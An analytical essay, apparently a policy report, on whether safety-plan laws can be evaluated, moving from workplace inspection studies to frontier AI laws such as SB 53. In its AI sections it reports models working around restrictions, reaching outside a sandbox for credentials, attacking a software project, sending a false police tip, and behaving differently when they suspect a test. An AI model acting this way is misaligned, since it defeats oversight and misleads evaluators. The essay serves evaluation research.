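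Li and Singleton (2017) used the same design to study inspections in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*. A federal programme put workplaces on its main inspection list if their injury rate exceeded a cutoff. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of an inspection by only 22.7 percentage points, so they divided the change in later injuries at the cutoff by the change in inspections, as with an instrumental variable. They estimated that an inspection prevented 1.79 injuries per 100 full-time workers in the following year, about 20 per cent of the injuries that led to time off, restricted work or a transfer. The drop in injuries at the cutoff must therefore have been only about 0.4 per 100 full-time workers. They found no effect in later years, and an earlier study that used the same method with data from 2007 alone found no significant effect.

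Employers probably didn't manipulate which side of the cutoff they fell on, since they reported their injuries before OSHA set each year's cutoff, and Li and Singleton found no bunching of firms just below it. But the estimate applies only to workplaces near the cutoff, which had high injury rates. It also can't be used to measure the effect of the safety rules, because workplaces on both sides had to follow them.

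### Firms that were already complying

A planning mandate should change little at a firm that already had a good plan. If some groups of firms had more to change than others, researchers can compare them even though the law covers everyone. Suppose 80 per cent of firms in one group adopt their first safety programme because of the law, compared with 20 per cent in another. Injuries fall by 14 per cent in the first group and 8 per cent in the second. If they would have fallen equally without the law, and the law affected only the new adopters, its effect on an adopter is roughly

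$$\frac{14-8}{0.8-0.2}=10\text{ per cent}$$

Firms without a programme were probably more dangerous to begin with and may have been catching up anyway. The estimate is too low if the law also made firms that already had a programme take it more seriously.

Few governments survey firms before they pass a law, so researchers often have to guess which firms were already complying. Hamideh and colleagues used union membership as a stand-in for prior compliance, because union apprenticeships in construction already teach much of what a safety programme covers. They followed plumbers, painters, electricians and roofers in 41 states from 1982 to 2008. In places with few union members, mandatory programmes cut recorded injuries by an estimated 32 per cent. The effect shrank as union membership rose, as one would expect if unionised employers had less to change.

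It is hard to believe that the mandates alone caused the 32 per cent fall. OSHA's own optimistic forecast was a fall of 15 to 35 per cent at employers that adopt a programme and about 12 per cent across all employers. For the average to fall by 32 per cent, including employers that ignored the law or already complied, the fall at those that responded would have to be much larger. Union membership is also associated with differences in wages and in workers' willingness to report injuries. Hamideh and colleagues tried to control for reporting, partly with compensation insurance rates and the share of Hispanic workers, but these are crude measures of whether injuries are recorded. They did not study deaths, which would have been a useful check.

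### Differences in enforcement

Even when a rule covers everyone, inspectors may enforce it much more in some places than in others. US mine regulators raised fines in April 2007 and announced in October that they would carry out every inspection the law required. Gmeiner and Gmeiner used the gap between these dates to separate the effects of the two measures. They found no improvement after the fines rose. After the October announcement, accidents fell by about 40 per cent at surface mines and 20 per cent at underground mines, but only where the local office had increased inspections by more than the median.

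This comparison assumes that mines under different offices would otherwise have changed in similar ways. The Crandall Canyon mine disaster in August 2007 doesn't easily explain why only some offices' mines improved, since it might have frightened mine managers everywhere. The result for fines is weaker, because mines had only six months to respond before inspections increased. The study also can't show what extra inspections would have achieved at the old level of fines. The result for underground mines looks suspiciously large, since their inspection rate rose by only about 10 per cent.

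### Inspections assigned at random

Choosing workplaces for inspection at random keeps the usual reasons for inspecting them from biasing the comparison with uninspected workplaces. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 California firms that Cal/OSHA had randomly chosen for inspection between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar firms that it had not. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent. The researchers used compensation claims instead of employers' logs because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which could hide a fall in injuries.

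The study wasn't quite a randomised trial, because the researchers didn't have the lists from which Cal/OSHA had randomly chosen firms and had to find matching firms themselves. The U.S. Department of Labor therefore rated the study's causal evidence as moderate, though it noted that the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections.

In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, the same researchers, Johnson, Levine and Toffel, used lists from a federal programme to compare 6,977 cases in which OSHA's software had randomly assigned a workplace to inspection with 9,164 in which it had not. Four years after the list year, inspectors had inspected 78 per cent of the assigned workplaces and 28 per cent of the others. OSHA told no workplace that it was on the list until an inspector arrived, so the assignment could hardly affect safety except through inspection.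 The researchers estimated that an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of about 9 per cent. Employers reported these injuries themselves, so a change in reporting could still bias the result.

Both studies measure the effect of an inspection on a firm. They can't measure the effect of the rules, because every firm in both groups already had to follow them. The invented figures below show how little we can learn about a rule from the first result.

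| True effect of the rule without an inspection | Injuries with no rule | Injuries with the rule | Injuries with the rule and an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 90.6 |
| Cuts injuries by 30% | 100 | 70 | 63.4 |
| Raises injuries by 10% | 100 | 110 | 99.7 |

A trial of inspections compares only the last two columns, which differ by 9.4 per cent in every row. Inspections might even have a small effect because a rule works well. If most firms comply as soon as the law takes effect, inspectors will find little to correct.

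In testimony to Congress about the California study, Levine (2012) acknowledged that the method does not capture how the threat of inspection affects other workplaces, or the effect of rules that firms obey without being inspected. He argued that the results are still indirect evidence about the rules, since enforcing useless ones should produce costs and no benefit. This is reasonable for the enforced rules as a whole, but most of them concerned particular hazards, such as unguarded machines, so the planning rule may have contributed much of the 9.4 per cent or none of it.

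### The federal rule on chemical accidents

EPA's Risk Management Program, which requires plans from facilities with dangerous chemicals, would be hard to evaluate with any of these designs. The first plans were due in June 1999, and each had to include the facility's accidents over the previous five years. An interrupted time series would therefore rely on a baseline that firms compiled from memory and old files to comply with the rule. If firms forgot some earlier accidents, the rule would look less effective than it was.

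When a federal rule covers every state, there are no uncovered states from which to build a synthetic control. A researcher could instead compare states by prior compliance. New Jersey had required similar plans since the 1980s, so the researcher could test whether accidents fell less there than elsewhere when the federal rule was introduced. However, this comparison would rely on one unusual state and few serious accidents.

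The chemical thresholds look more promising. A facility falls under the programme if it holds, for example, more than 10,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia in a process. But OSHA's process safety rule starts at the same quantity of ammonia, so comparing facilities above and below that threshold would measure the combined effect of both rules. Some facilities also keep less on site to avoid regulation, and those below the threshold don't have to file an accident history. A researcher would need another record of accidents that covers both groups equally well.

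Differences in enforcement are probably the easiest to use, because EPA could choose at random which facilities to inspect first. With enough facilities, researchers could then tell whether inspections reduce the more common accidents, but not how many accidents would have happened if Congress had never required the plans.

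## Could anyone tell whether frontier AI safety plan laws prevent catastrophes?

A frontier AI safety plan is a developer's published account of how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. California has required large developers to write and follow one since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. The European Union has similar rules. Like the mandates for factories and refineries, these laws let firms choose their own safeguards.

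### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires a plan from any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. The plan must address the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law covers incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

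SB 53 lists ten topics for the plan, including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must review the plan every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. But the law sets no minimum standard. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that developers only had to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, but the enacted law doesn't require them.

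New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, signed amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses SB 53's thresholds and ten topics but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic.

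The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice or in another way. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that developers following the code should have a plan before a model goes on the market. The plan should define tiers of risk by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026).

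| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches, other limits for other harms |
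| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Congress could still override the state laws. President Trump issued an executive order aimed at them in December 2025, but Zhang and colleagues note that pre-empting a state law generally takes an act of Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override state AI laws. Neither appears to have passed by early December. The dispute continued in late November, when the privacy group EPIC argued that no president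 or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so it could cease to have effect before anyone finishes evaluating it.

### A few developers with customers everywhere

SB 53 covers very few companies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies worldwide that had published safety plans, and some of those may fall below California's thresholds. New York will publish a list of the large developers that register with it. These catastrophes are also so rare that getting through 2026 without one would be almost no evidence of whether the laws prevent them.

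The usual comparison between states doesn't work either, because developers sell the same models everywhere. Suppose SB 53 cuts the yearly chance that a model causes a catastrophe from 2 to 1 per cent. The chance falls just as much for people in Texas as in California, so a difference-in-differences study of the two states would estimate an effect of zero.

A researcher could instead try comparing developers that need a plan with those that don't. A company that trains a model above the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million doesn't need one. However, there are probably only a handful of such companies, and they still have to report incidents and publish basic information about their models.

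Chinese developers are a more obvious comparison group, but they have been adopting similar practices. Zhang and colleagues report that 17 Chinese companies promised in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before release, and five more signed an updated version in 2025. Chinese regulations already required security assessments for many public AI services, though mostly to control content and ordinary security problems. Some Chinese developers may also fall under the American laws, since SB 53 has no exemption for foreign companies and New York's law covers frontier models that operate even partly in the state.

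The group of developers covered by the law may also change during a study. From January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions that determine who is covered, and its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invites public comments on them. More companies will pass 10²⁶ operations as computing gets cheaper. If the newcomers have fewer incidents than the original developers, the average number of incidents per developer will fall even if no developer has become safer.

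### Voluntary plans came first

The legislatures of California and New York found that the major developers already published safety plans. According to Stelling and colleagues, the twelve companies published theirs after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The effect of a law is therefore the difference between a compulsory plan and what the developer would have done voluntarily.

That difference could be large if voluntary plans were getting weaker. Stelling and colleagues found that some revised plans contained weaker or less specific commitments, without a clear justification. Suppose a plan scores 30 out of 100 before a law and 26 two years later, but would have fallen to 18 without the law. The law then added 8 points, even though the score fell.

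A law can also make plans weaker. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own plan, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Stelling and colleagues already found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in what plans say about major decisions like pausing development. They also note that what would legally count as breaking a plan is unclear. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so legal risk may not have much influence on what such a company promises.

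It is also unclear when the law's influence began. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but the governor signed it in September 2025, and he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year before that. Developers could have strengthened their plans at any point to try to avoid tougher rules. If they did, a study that used 2025 as its baseline would miss part of the law's effect.

### Overlapping rules and a moving baseline

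The EU's duties, SB 53 and New York's law all start within a year and a half of one another, and a voluntary federal agreement falls in the same period. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. These steps implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which dates from September. New York's law takes effect the day after that deadline. If developers' safety practices improve in 2027, an interrupted time series can't show whether the auditors or the law caused the improvement.

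Overlapping rules could also affect the incident record. California may let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of its own, and that standard doesn't have to require reports to California. If developers switched, California's incident count could drop to zero even if incidents continued. New York avoids this problem by requiring developers to send it copies of their federal reports.

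Frontier models are changing too quickly for a stable baseline. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 and OpenAI's o3 among the leading models of March 2025. By December 2026, the best public models from the same companies were Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which can do far more without supervision. Incident rates from 2025 are a poor guide to how often models like these would cause incidents without a law.

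Growing use creates a similar problem. If people give AI systems three times as many tasks and a law halves incidents per task, incidents still rise by 50 per cent. Dividing incidents by tasks corrects for this only if the tasks stay about equally risky, which is unlikely when people are giving the systems longer and more important tasks.

### What incident reports would show

Both state laws define a critical safety incident as harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, or theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The theft of a dangerous model isn't an incident until someone gets hurt, so the official record will leave out many near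 misses.

It could also leave out incidents like those Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In one case in July, a model had sent a false tip to a police website. The police marked the tip as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, October 2026).

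SB 53 probably didn't require a report of the false tip, because the tip injured nobody and deceived the police rather than the developer. The EU's rules may have a similar gap. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the AI Act, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026).

Slow detection is a problem even for incidents the laws cover. California's 15-day limit starts when the developer discovers the incident, so if discovery takes two months, a report can arrive two and a half months after the event and still be on time. Delays can also create false trends. Suppose a developer has one incident a month, takes two months to find each one, and starts counting in January. It will record 10 incidents in the first year and 12 in the second, an apparent rise of 20 per cent. If it improves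 its monitoring and finds every incident immediately from the start of the second year, it will record 14 that year, including two from the year before.

Developers may never find many of the incidents, and there is no second record to show how many they miss, as there is with compensation claims for workplace injuries. Someone who deletes a false message as spam may never learn that a model wrote it. Members of the public can report incidents to California, but they would have to know that a frontier model was involved.

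The laws will probably also change the share of incidents that developers report. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. Under the EU code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes reporting less risky. Recorded incidents could therefore rise in the first few years even if the models are getting safer. Comparisons between companies have the same weakness, because a company that discloses many incidents may just be looking harder for them.

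Outsiders will see only part of the record. In California, developers submit their incident reports and their summaries of risks from internal use confidentially, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* listing gives January 1, 2027, as the due date for the state's first public report on incidents. New York's first report is due a year later. Both states will publish only anonymised and combined information about the incidents officials have reviewed since the previous report. A researcher may therefore be unable to tell whether three incidents happened at one company or three, or in which year they happened.

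### When a model suspects a test

Behaviour tests can produce far more data than incident reports. Researchers put a model in an invented situation where it could do something harmful, repeat this many times, and count how often it does so. But the results may not reflect what the model does in real use if it behaves differently when a situation looks like a test.

The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. If s is the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, the rate of bad behaviour that researchers observe is

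$$s\,m_{\text{suspects}}+(1-s)\,m_{\text{doesn't suspect}}$$

where each m is the rate of bad behaviour in those runs. Suppose that two models both misbehave 40 per cent of the time when they don't suspect a test and never when they do. If the older model suspects a test in half of the runs, researchers will observe bad behaviour 20 per cent of the time. If the newer one suspects a test in 96 per cent of runs, they will observe it only 1.6 per cent of the time. Bad behaviour seems to have fallen by 92 per cent, but the newer model is just as dangerous when it doesn't suspect a test.

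Something like this may have affected one of Anthropic's own tests, which ran models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a restricted environment meant to contain them). Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026). Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic said makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Much of the improvement may be genuine, but it could still come from better training that Anthropic would have done without any law.

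A model that considers that it might be in a test doesn't necessarily act on that thought. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the UK AI Security Institute (October 2026) replayed a scenario in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make attacks less frequent. A model may also suspect a test during ordinary use. If it did so 96 per cent of the time, as in testing, and reacted in the same way, its test results could be a fair guide to its normal behaviour.

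Researchers could look only at runs in which the model showed no suspicion that it was being tested. If it showed suspicion in 96 per cent of runs, that would leave about 40 out of 1,000. Those runs may involve unusual situations, and the model may have suspected a test without saying so.

### Grading the plans

Plans are much easier to examine than catastrophes. Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve plans against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A plan that matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion would score 54 per cent, so developers could score higher by adopting each other's methods.

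Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks nobody had identified before. None scored above 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

These grades measure what companies promise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the promises may not match what companies do. They also acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement and that they graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could raise its score by adding a few pages to its plan without changing how it develops models, or score poorly despite taking precautions it never wrote down.

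Grades could still help show whether a law changes plans. SB 53 requires developers to describe their internal governance, but not to state how much risk they will accept. Suppose scores for governance rise by 20 points after the law, and scores for defining acceptable risk rise by 5. If both would have risen equally without the law, then the law added 15 points to the governance scores.

The assumption of equal trends is doubtful, however. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may find governance easier to improve because they can copy established practices from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still developing. Governance scores might therefore have risen faster even without SB 53. The EU code also complicates the comparison because it calls for measurable risk tiers, which could raise the scores that SB 53 was not expected to affect.

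### Judging the laws without counting catastrophes

One response to these problems is to give up on measuring outcomes. Carpenter and colleagues compare AI with medicine. Researchers may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and how to test for it. With frontier AI, they can't list all the events they should count. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that institutions can't wait for incident data to accumulate, because the possible harms are severe and there may be little time to respond. On this view, a law that we could evaluate only after several catastrophes would already have failed.

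The laws would then need a different justification. One could estimate how much a law would have to reduce risk to be worth its cost. If compliance costs a total of $50 million a year and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the law breaks even if it reduces the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. No study could detect a change that small, but people can still discuss whether it is plausible. Their answer depends on how well they think planning works, so someone who thinks the plans are mostly paperwork has little reason to accept this justification.

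These laws could also be justified by the transparency they create. The California Legislature stated that it intended to create more transparency, and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to build the evidence needed for future regulation. A law can also fail by this standard, if the information it produces is too unreliable to base later rules on. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether developers follow their plans, and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

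The other response is to test the steps between the law and the harm. Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence for AI policy should include simulations, adversarial testing and lessons from other industries, as well as observed harms. They also recommend policies that generate better evidence. Several of the intermediate steps are already open to study:

- **From law to plan.** Researchers can compare versions of a plan from before and after SB 53, and check whether developers justify weaker commitments as the law requires.
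- **From plan to practice.** Large developers must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, so researchers can compare these summaries with the tests that the plan promised.
- **From practice to hazard.** Outside testers can try to get past a developer's safeguards, for example by seeking help with a dangerous task, and measure how often they succeed.

These studies have some of the same weaknesses. A developer writes its own summary and may redact trade secrets and security information. Safeguards that stop hired testers may not stop a determined government. It would also be hard to show that a law caused a developer to run its tests.

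Even so, the intermediate steps can show that a law isn't working. If developers skip a third of the tests in their plans, those tests can't reduce risk. Testing also does little to prevent a catastrophe if developers release models regardless of the results. Good results on these steps would be weaker evidence that the law works, as they are for refineries. Lawmakers can reasonably give up on measuring catastrophes for now, but they should still check whether the plans change what developers do.

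## How could a frontier AI plan law be made measurable from the start?

A legislature can decide what frontier developers must record and when they must start, though it can't change how few developers there are. A law's evaluability is how well it is set up for researchers to measure its effects later. The term comes from evaluability assessment, a check that evaluators make before they pay for a full evaluation. *Evaluability assessment to improve public health programs* credits Joseph Wholey with originating this check. It can identify a programme that is unlikely to work in its current form, but it can't show that a programme works.

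BetterEvaluation's *Evaluability assessment* lists three things to examine: whether a sound theory explains how the programme would produce its results, whether the necessary data exist, and whether anyone would use the findings. California's SB 53 is weak on data but does fairly well on the other two, because better plans could plausibly lead to safer practice and legislators will reconsider the law's scope every year.

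### Two laws with built-in reviews

British law makes oil and gas companies write a safety case for each offshore installation, explaining how they control the risk of a major accident. Operating without a case that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has accepted is an offence. Parliament introduced this requirement in 1992, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 men. The 2015 version requires a review, at least every five years, of how far the rules achieve their objectives. The first review, HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2020), concluded that the rules were achieving their objectives and recommended keeping them.

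That verdict relied on opinions. Burger (2019), in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, reports that 20 of 21 companies, 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 inspectors agreed that a safety case is the most effective way to control major hazards. The one company that disagreed said few people read safety cases. Burger gave this objection little weight because the other answers were so positive. But people who write and check safety cases for a living aren't well placed to say how many explosions would have happened without these documents. HSE also surveyed site operators for its *COMAH 2015 post-implementation review (PIR)* of the rules on chemical accidents, using a questionnaire that took 10 to 15 minutes.

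HSE thought it was too soon to judge the lasting effects of the 2015 rules, so it concentrated on the cost of switching to them, which was about £43 million instead of the predicted £66 million. The 320 installations had switched at different times over three years. If HSE had chosen the order at random, it could have compared leaks at early and late installations, although the 2015 changes were probably too small to make a visible difference.

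Scotland's minimum price for alcohol received a far better evaluation, though it isn't a planning mandate. Under the 2012 Act, the price would lapse after six years unless the Scottish Parliament voted to keep it, and ministers had to report after five years on its effects on specific outcomes and groups. The Scottish Government's *Alcohol (Minimum Pricing) (Scotland) Act 2012* describes how the evaluators first set out the steps by which a higher price should reduce harm. They then gathered studies of each step, using England as the comparison where possible.

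Comparing Scotland with England and Wales made a large difference. Robson's *The Alcohol (Minimum Pricing)(Scotland) Act 2012 (Continuation) Order 2024* cites a study in which shop sales of alcohol fell by only 1.3 per cent in Scotland but rose by 2.5 per cent in England and Wales. The evaluators found strong evidence that the minimum price had reduced deaths caused directly by alcohol. Opponents objected that this conclusion relied on one study with uncertain results. In April 2024 the Scottish Parliament voted to keep the minimum price and raise it.

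An AI regulator can't arrange the conditions Scotland had, which were a neighbour without the policy and a harm that kills people every week. But both countries had a review clause, and only one got a useful answer about outcomes. If a clause requires officials to review whether a law has met its objectives, they can answer with a survey. The clause needs to name the outcomes, and someone has to organise the data before the law starts.

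### What developers would need to record

A baseline shows what developers were doing before the law. California can no longer collect one as events happen, and New York has only weeks left to do so. Researchers already have a baseline for the plans. Stelling and colleagues published a score, quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so another team can grade later plans in the same way. Developers could partly reconstruct a baseline for incidents by running today's monitoring software over stored logs, but keeping logs longer costs money and puts users' privacy at risk. Even a complete baseline wouldn't show how newer models would have behaved without the law.

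Incident counts also have to stay comparable when definitions change. Bommasani and colleagues, in their report for California's governor, recommend starting with a narrow set of harms and revising the criteria as reports come in, because broad criteria in other fields have sometimes made the important reports hard to find. Officials can keep the counts comparable by classifying each report under both the old and the new definition. Suppose the count rises from 20 to 50 in the year the state widens its definition, but only 18 of the 50 meet the old one. The count under the old definition then fell by 10 per cent. Classifying reports twice takes extra staff time, and there are still no earlier counts for the newly included harms.

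Incident counts mean little without a measure of exposure, which is how much opportunity there was for something to go wrong. For AI, this could be the number of tasks, the number of users, or agent hours (the total time AI agents spend working). Evaluators also need to know each developer's capture rate, the share of incidents it detects and records, because a developer that looks harder will record more incidents.

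Developers could report the share of activity they monitor and how many people review alerts. Auditors could measure the capture rate more directly with a drill, planting staged incidents in the logs without warning the monitoring team. If the team finds 30 of 50, the rate is roughly 60 per cent. The table shows how the three records fit together for an invented developer.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
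|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 12 | 27 | +125% |
| Share of staged incidents found | 60% | 90% | +50% |
| Estimated true incidents | 20 | 30 | +50% |
| Agent hours | 40 million | 80 million | +100% |
| Estimated incidents per million hours | 0.5 | 0.375 | −25% |

The raw count more than doubles while the estimated rate falls by a quarter. With so few incidents, the true change could be anything from a fall of nearly two-thirds to a rise of about half. The drills may also overstate how well a developer detects the kinds of incidents that auditors haven't thought to stage.

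Agent hours also differ in risk. Suppose supervised agents cause 1 incident per million hours and unsupervised agents cause 10, and a law cuts both rates by a fifth. If unsupervised work meanwhile grows from 10 to 50 per cent of all hours, the overall rate still rises from 1.9 to 4.4 incidents per million hours. Developers would have to report hours separately by level of supervision and access, such as whether an agent can use the live internet.

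Developers probably already track much of this for billing, so the main drawback for them is disclosing commercially sensitive figures. Bommasani and colleagues cite an index in which 14 developers averaged only 15 per cent for openness about how people use their models and what effects this has, their lowest score in any area. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often can't measure use at all. For these models, the California report suggests that the companies hosting or distributing them provide regular figures.

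### Outside tests, access and a published plan

Independent testing reduces reliance on developers' own claims. But companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, so testers risk losing access or facing legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour, which would give good-faith testers legal protection like that available to people who look for security flaws. Bommasani and colleagues support the idea, but SB 53 doesn't include it. A safe harbour would cost the state little, though some people might use it as cover for an attack.

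Full audits cost much more because auditors have to examine internal records and interview staff. They also leave two problems from earlier sections unsolved. A model may behave better when a situation looks like a test, and more spending can't fix that. An auditor who depends on the developer for future work may also be lenient, but a regulator could deal with this by charging every developer a levy and assigning the auditors itself.

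Researchers outside government would also need the underlying records. SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments and employees' reports from California's public records law (California Legislature), and the state will publish only combined figures. Approved researchers could work with individual reports in a secure facility, as they do with tax and health records in some countries. The state would have to pay for staff and security, and check results before anyone published them. Even with names removed, a reader who follows the industry could often guess which company had an incident, because there are so few developers.

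An evaluation plan, published before the results come in, specifies the main outcomes, the comparison and the size of effect that would matter. It takes very little work and stops evaluators from testing twenty outcomes and reporting only the one that improved. It also stops a government from redefining success after a disappointing result. It can't cover every new risk, so evaluators should be free to add outcomes later, as long as they label them as additions.

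### Creating a comparison

Even with better records, evaluators can't tell what would have happened without the law. To find out, they need to compare developers that face different requirements at the same time, for reasons unrelated to how safe those developers are.

A law could have the regulator vary audits at random. If the regulator can't audit every developer each year, it can choose the order at random. It can also give every developer a basic audit and choose at random which ones get a deeper one. As with California's random workplace inspections, researchers can use either design to estimate the effect of an audit, or of a deeper one, but not the effect of rules that every developer must follow.

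Phasing in duties could come closer to measuring the effect of the rules themselves. The law could require half of the developers to arrange outside tests of their cybersecurity safeguards in the first year and their biological safeguards in the second, while the other half do the reverse. Each developer would then have a covered risk to compare with an uncovered one, and all of them would do the same amount of work. This design delays half of the protections by a year, and it fails if a developer uses what it learns from testing one set of safeguards to improve the other.

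Size thresholds let researchers compare covered and uncovered developers without a lottery, but few developers are likely to be close to SB 53's revenue threshold, and those that are can anticipate crossing it. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers can estimate a model's training computation before they begin, which helps them prepare but would also help them stay below a computing threshold. If the state later moves a threshold, researchers can follow the newly covered companies from before the change. But policy endogeneity is also a problem here, because the state may move the threshold in response to those companies becoming more dangerous.

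### Six developers and two audits a year

Suppose a law covers six developers and the regulator can afford two audits a year. It draws lots for the order.

| End of year | Audited | Not yet audited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, D | B, C, E, F |
| 2 | A, B, D, F | C, E |
| 3 | All six | None |

At the end of each year, outside testers make 100 attempts to get past each developer's safeguards. In year 1, they succeed least often against A and D, the two audited developers. The lottery could have picked any of 15 pairs, so even if audits made no difference, there would be a 1 in 15 chance, or nearly 7 per cent, that the audited pair would be the best two. No first-year result could therefore meet the usual 5 per cent standard. A thousand attempts per developer wouldn't change this, because there would still be only six developers.

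The evidence can be stronger after the second year. Six developers can be audited in pairs in 90 possible orders, so the chance that the results would fit the actual order best by luck is 1 in 90. To meet the 5 per cent standard, no more than 4 of the 90 orders, counting the actual one, could fit the results at least as well as the actual order does, which would require a large and consistent effect. By the third year, no unaudited developers remain for comparison.

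The regulator can learn more by also choosing at random which of each company's promises to audit. Suppose each plan contains 40 promises that an auditor can check, such as running a certain test before release. The auditor checks 20 at random and tells the developer what was wrong. Six months later, a second team checks all 40. After three years there are 120 promises in each group. If developers are keeping 75 per cent of the promises the auditor checked and 60 per cent of the others, a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in 80.

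This would be good evidence that checking a promise makes a developer more likely to keep it. The gap would overstate the effect if developers took staff away from the unchecked promises, and understate it if one bad finding led them to fix everything. The second team's results would also show how many promises developers break, including those nobody had checked before.

None of this would show whether audits prevent catastrophes. If each unaudited developer had a 2 per cent chance of causing one in any year, and an audit halved that chance from then on, there would be a 79 per cent chance of no catastrophe over the three years. If the regulator instead kept three developers audited and three unaudited, it would need about 770 years for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect of audits.

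### What the current laws already provide

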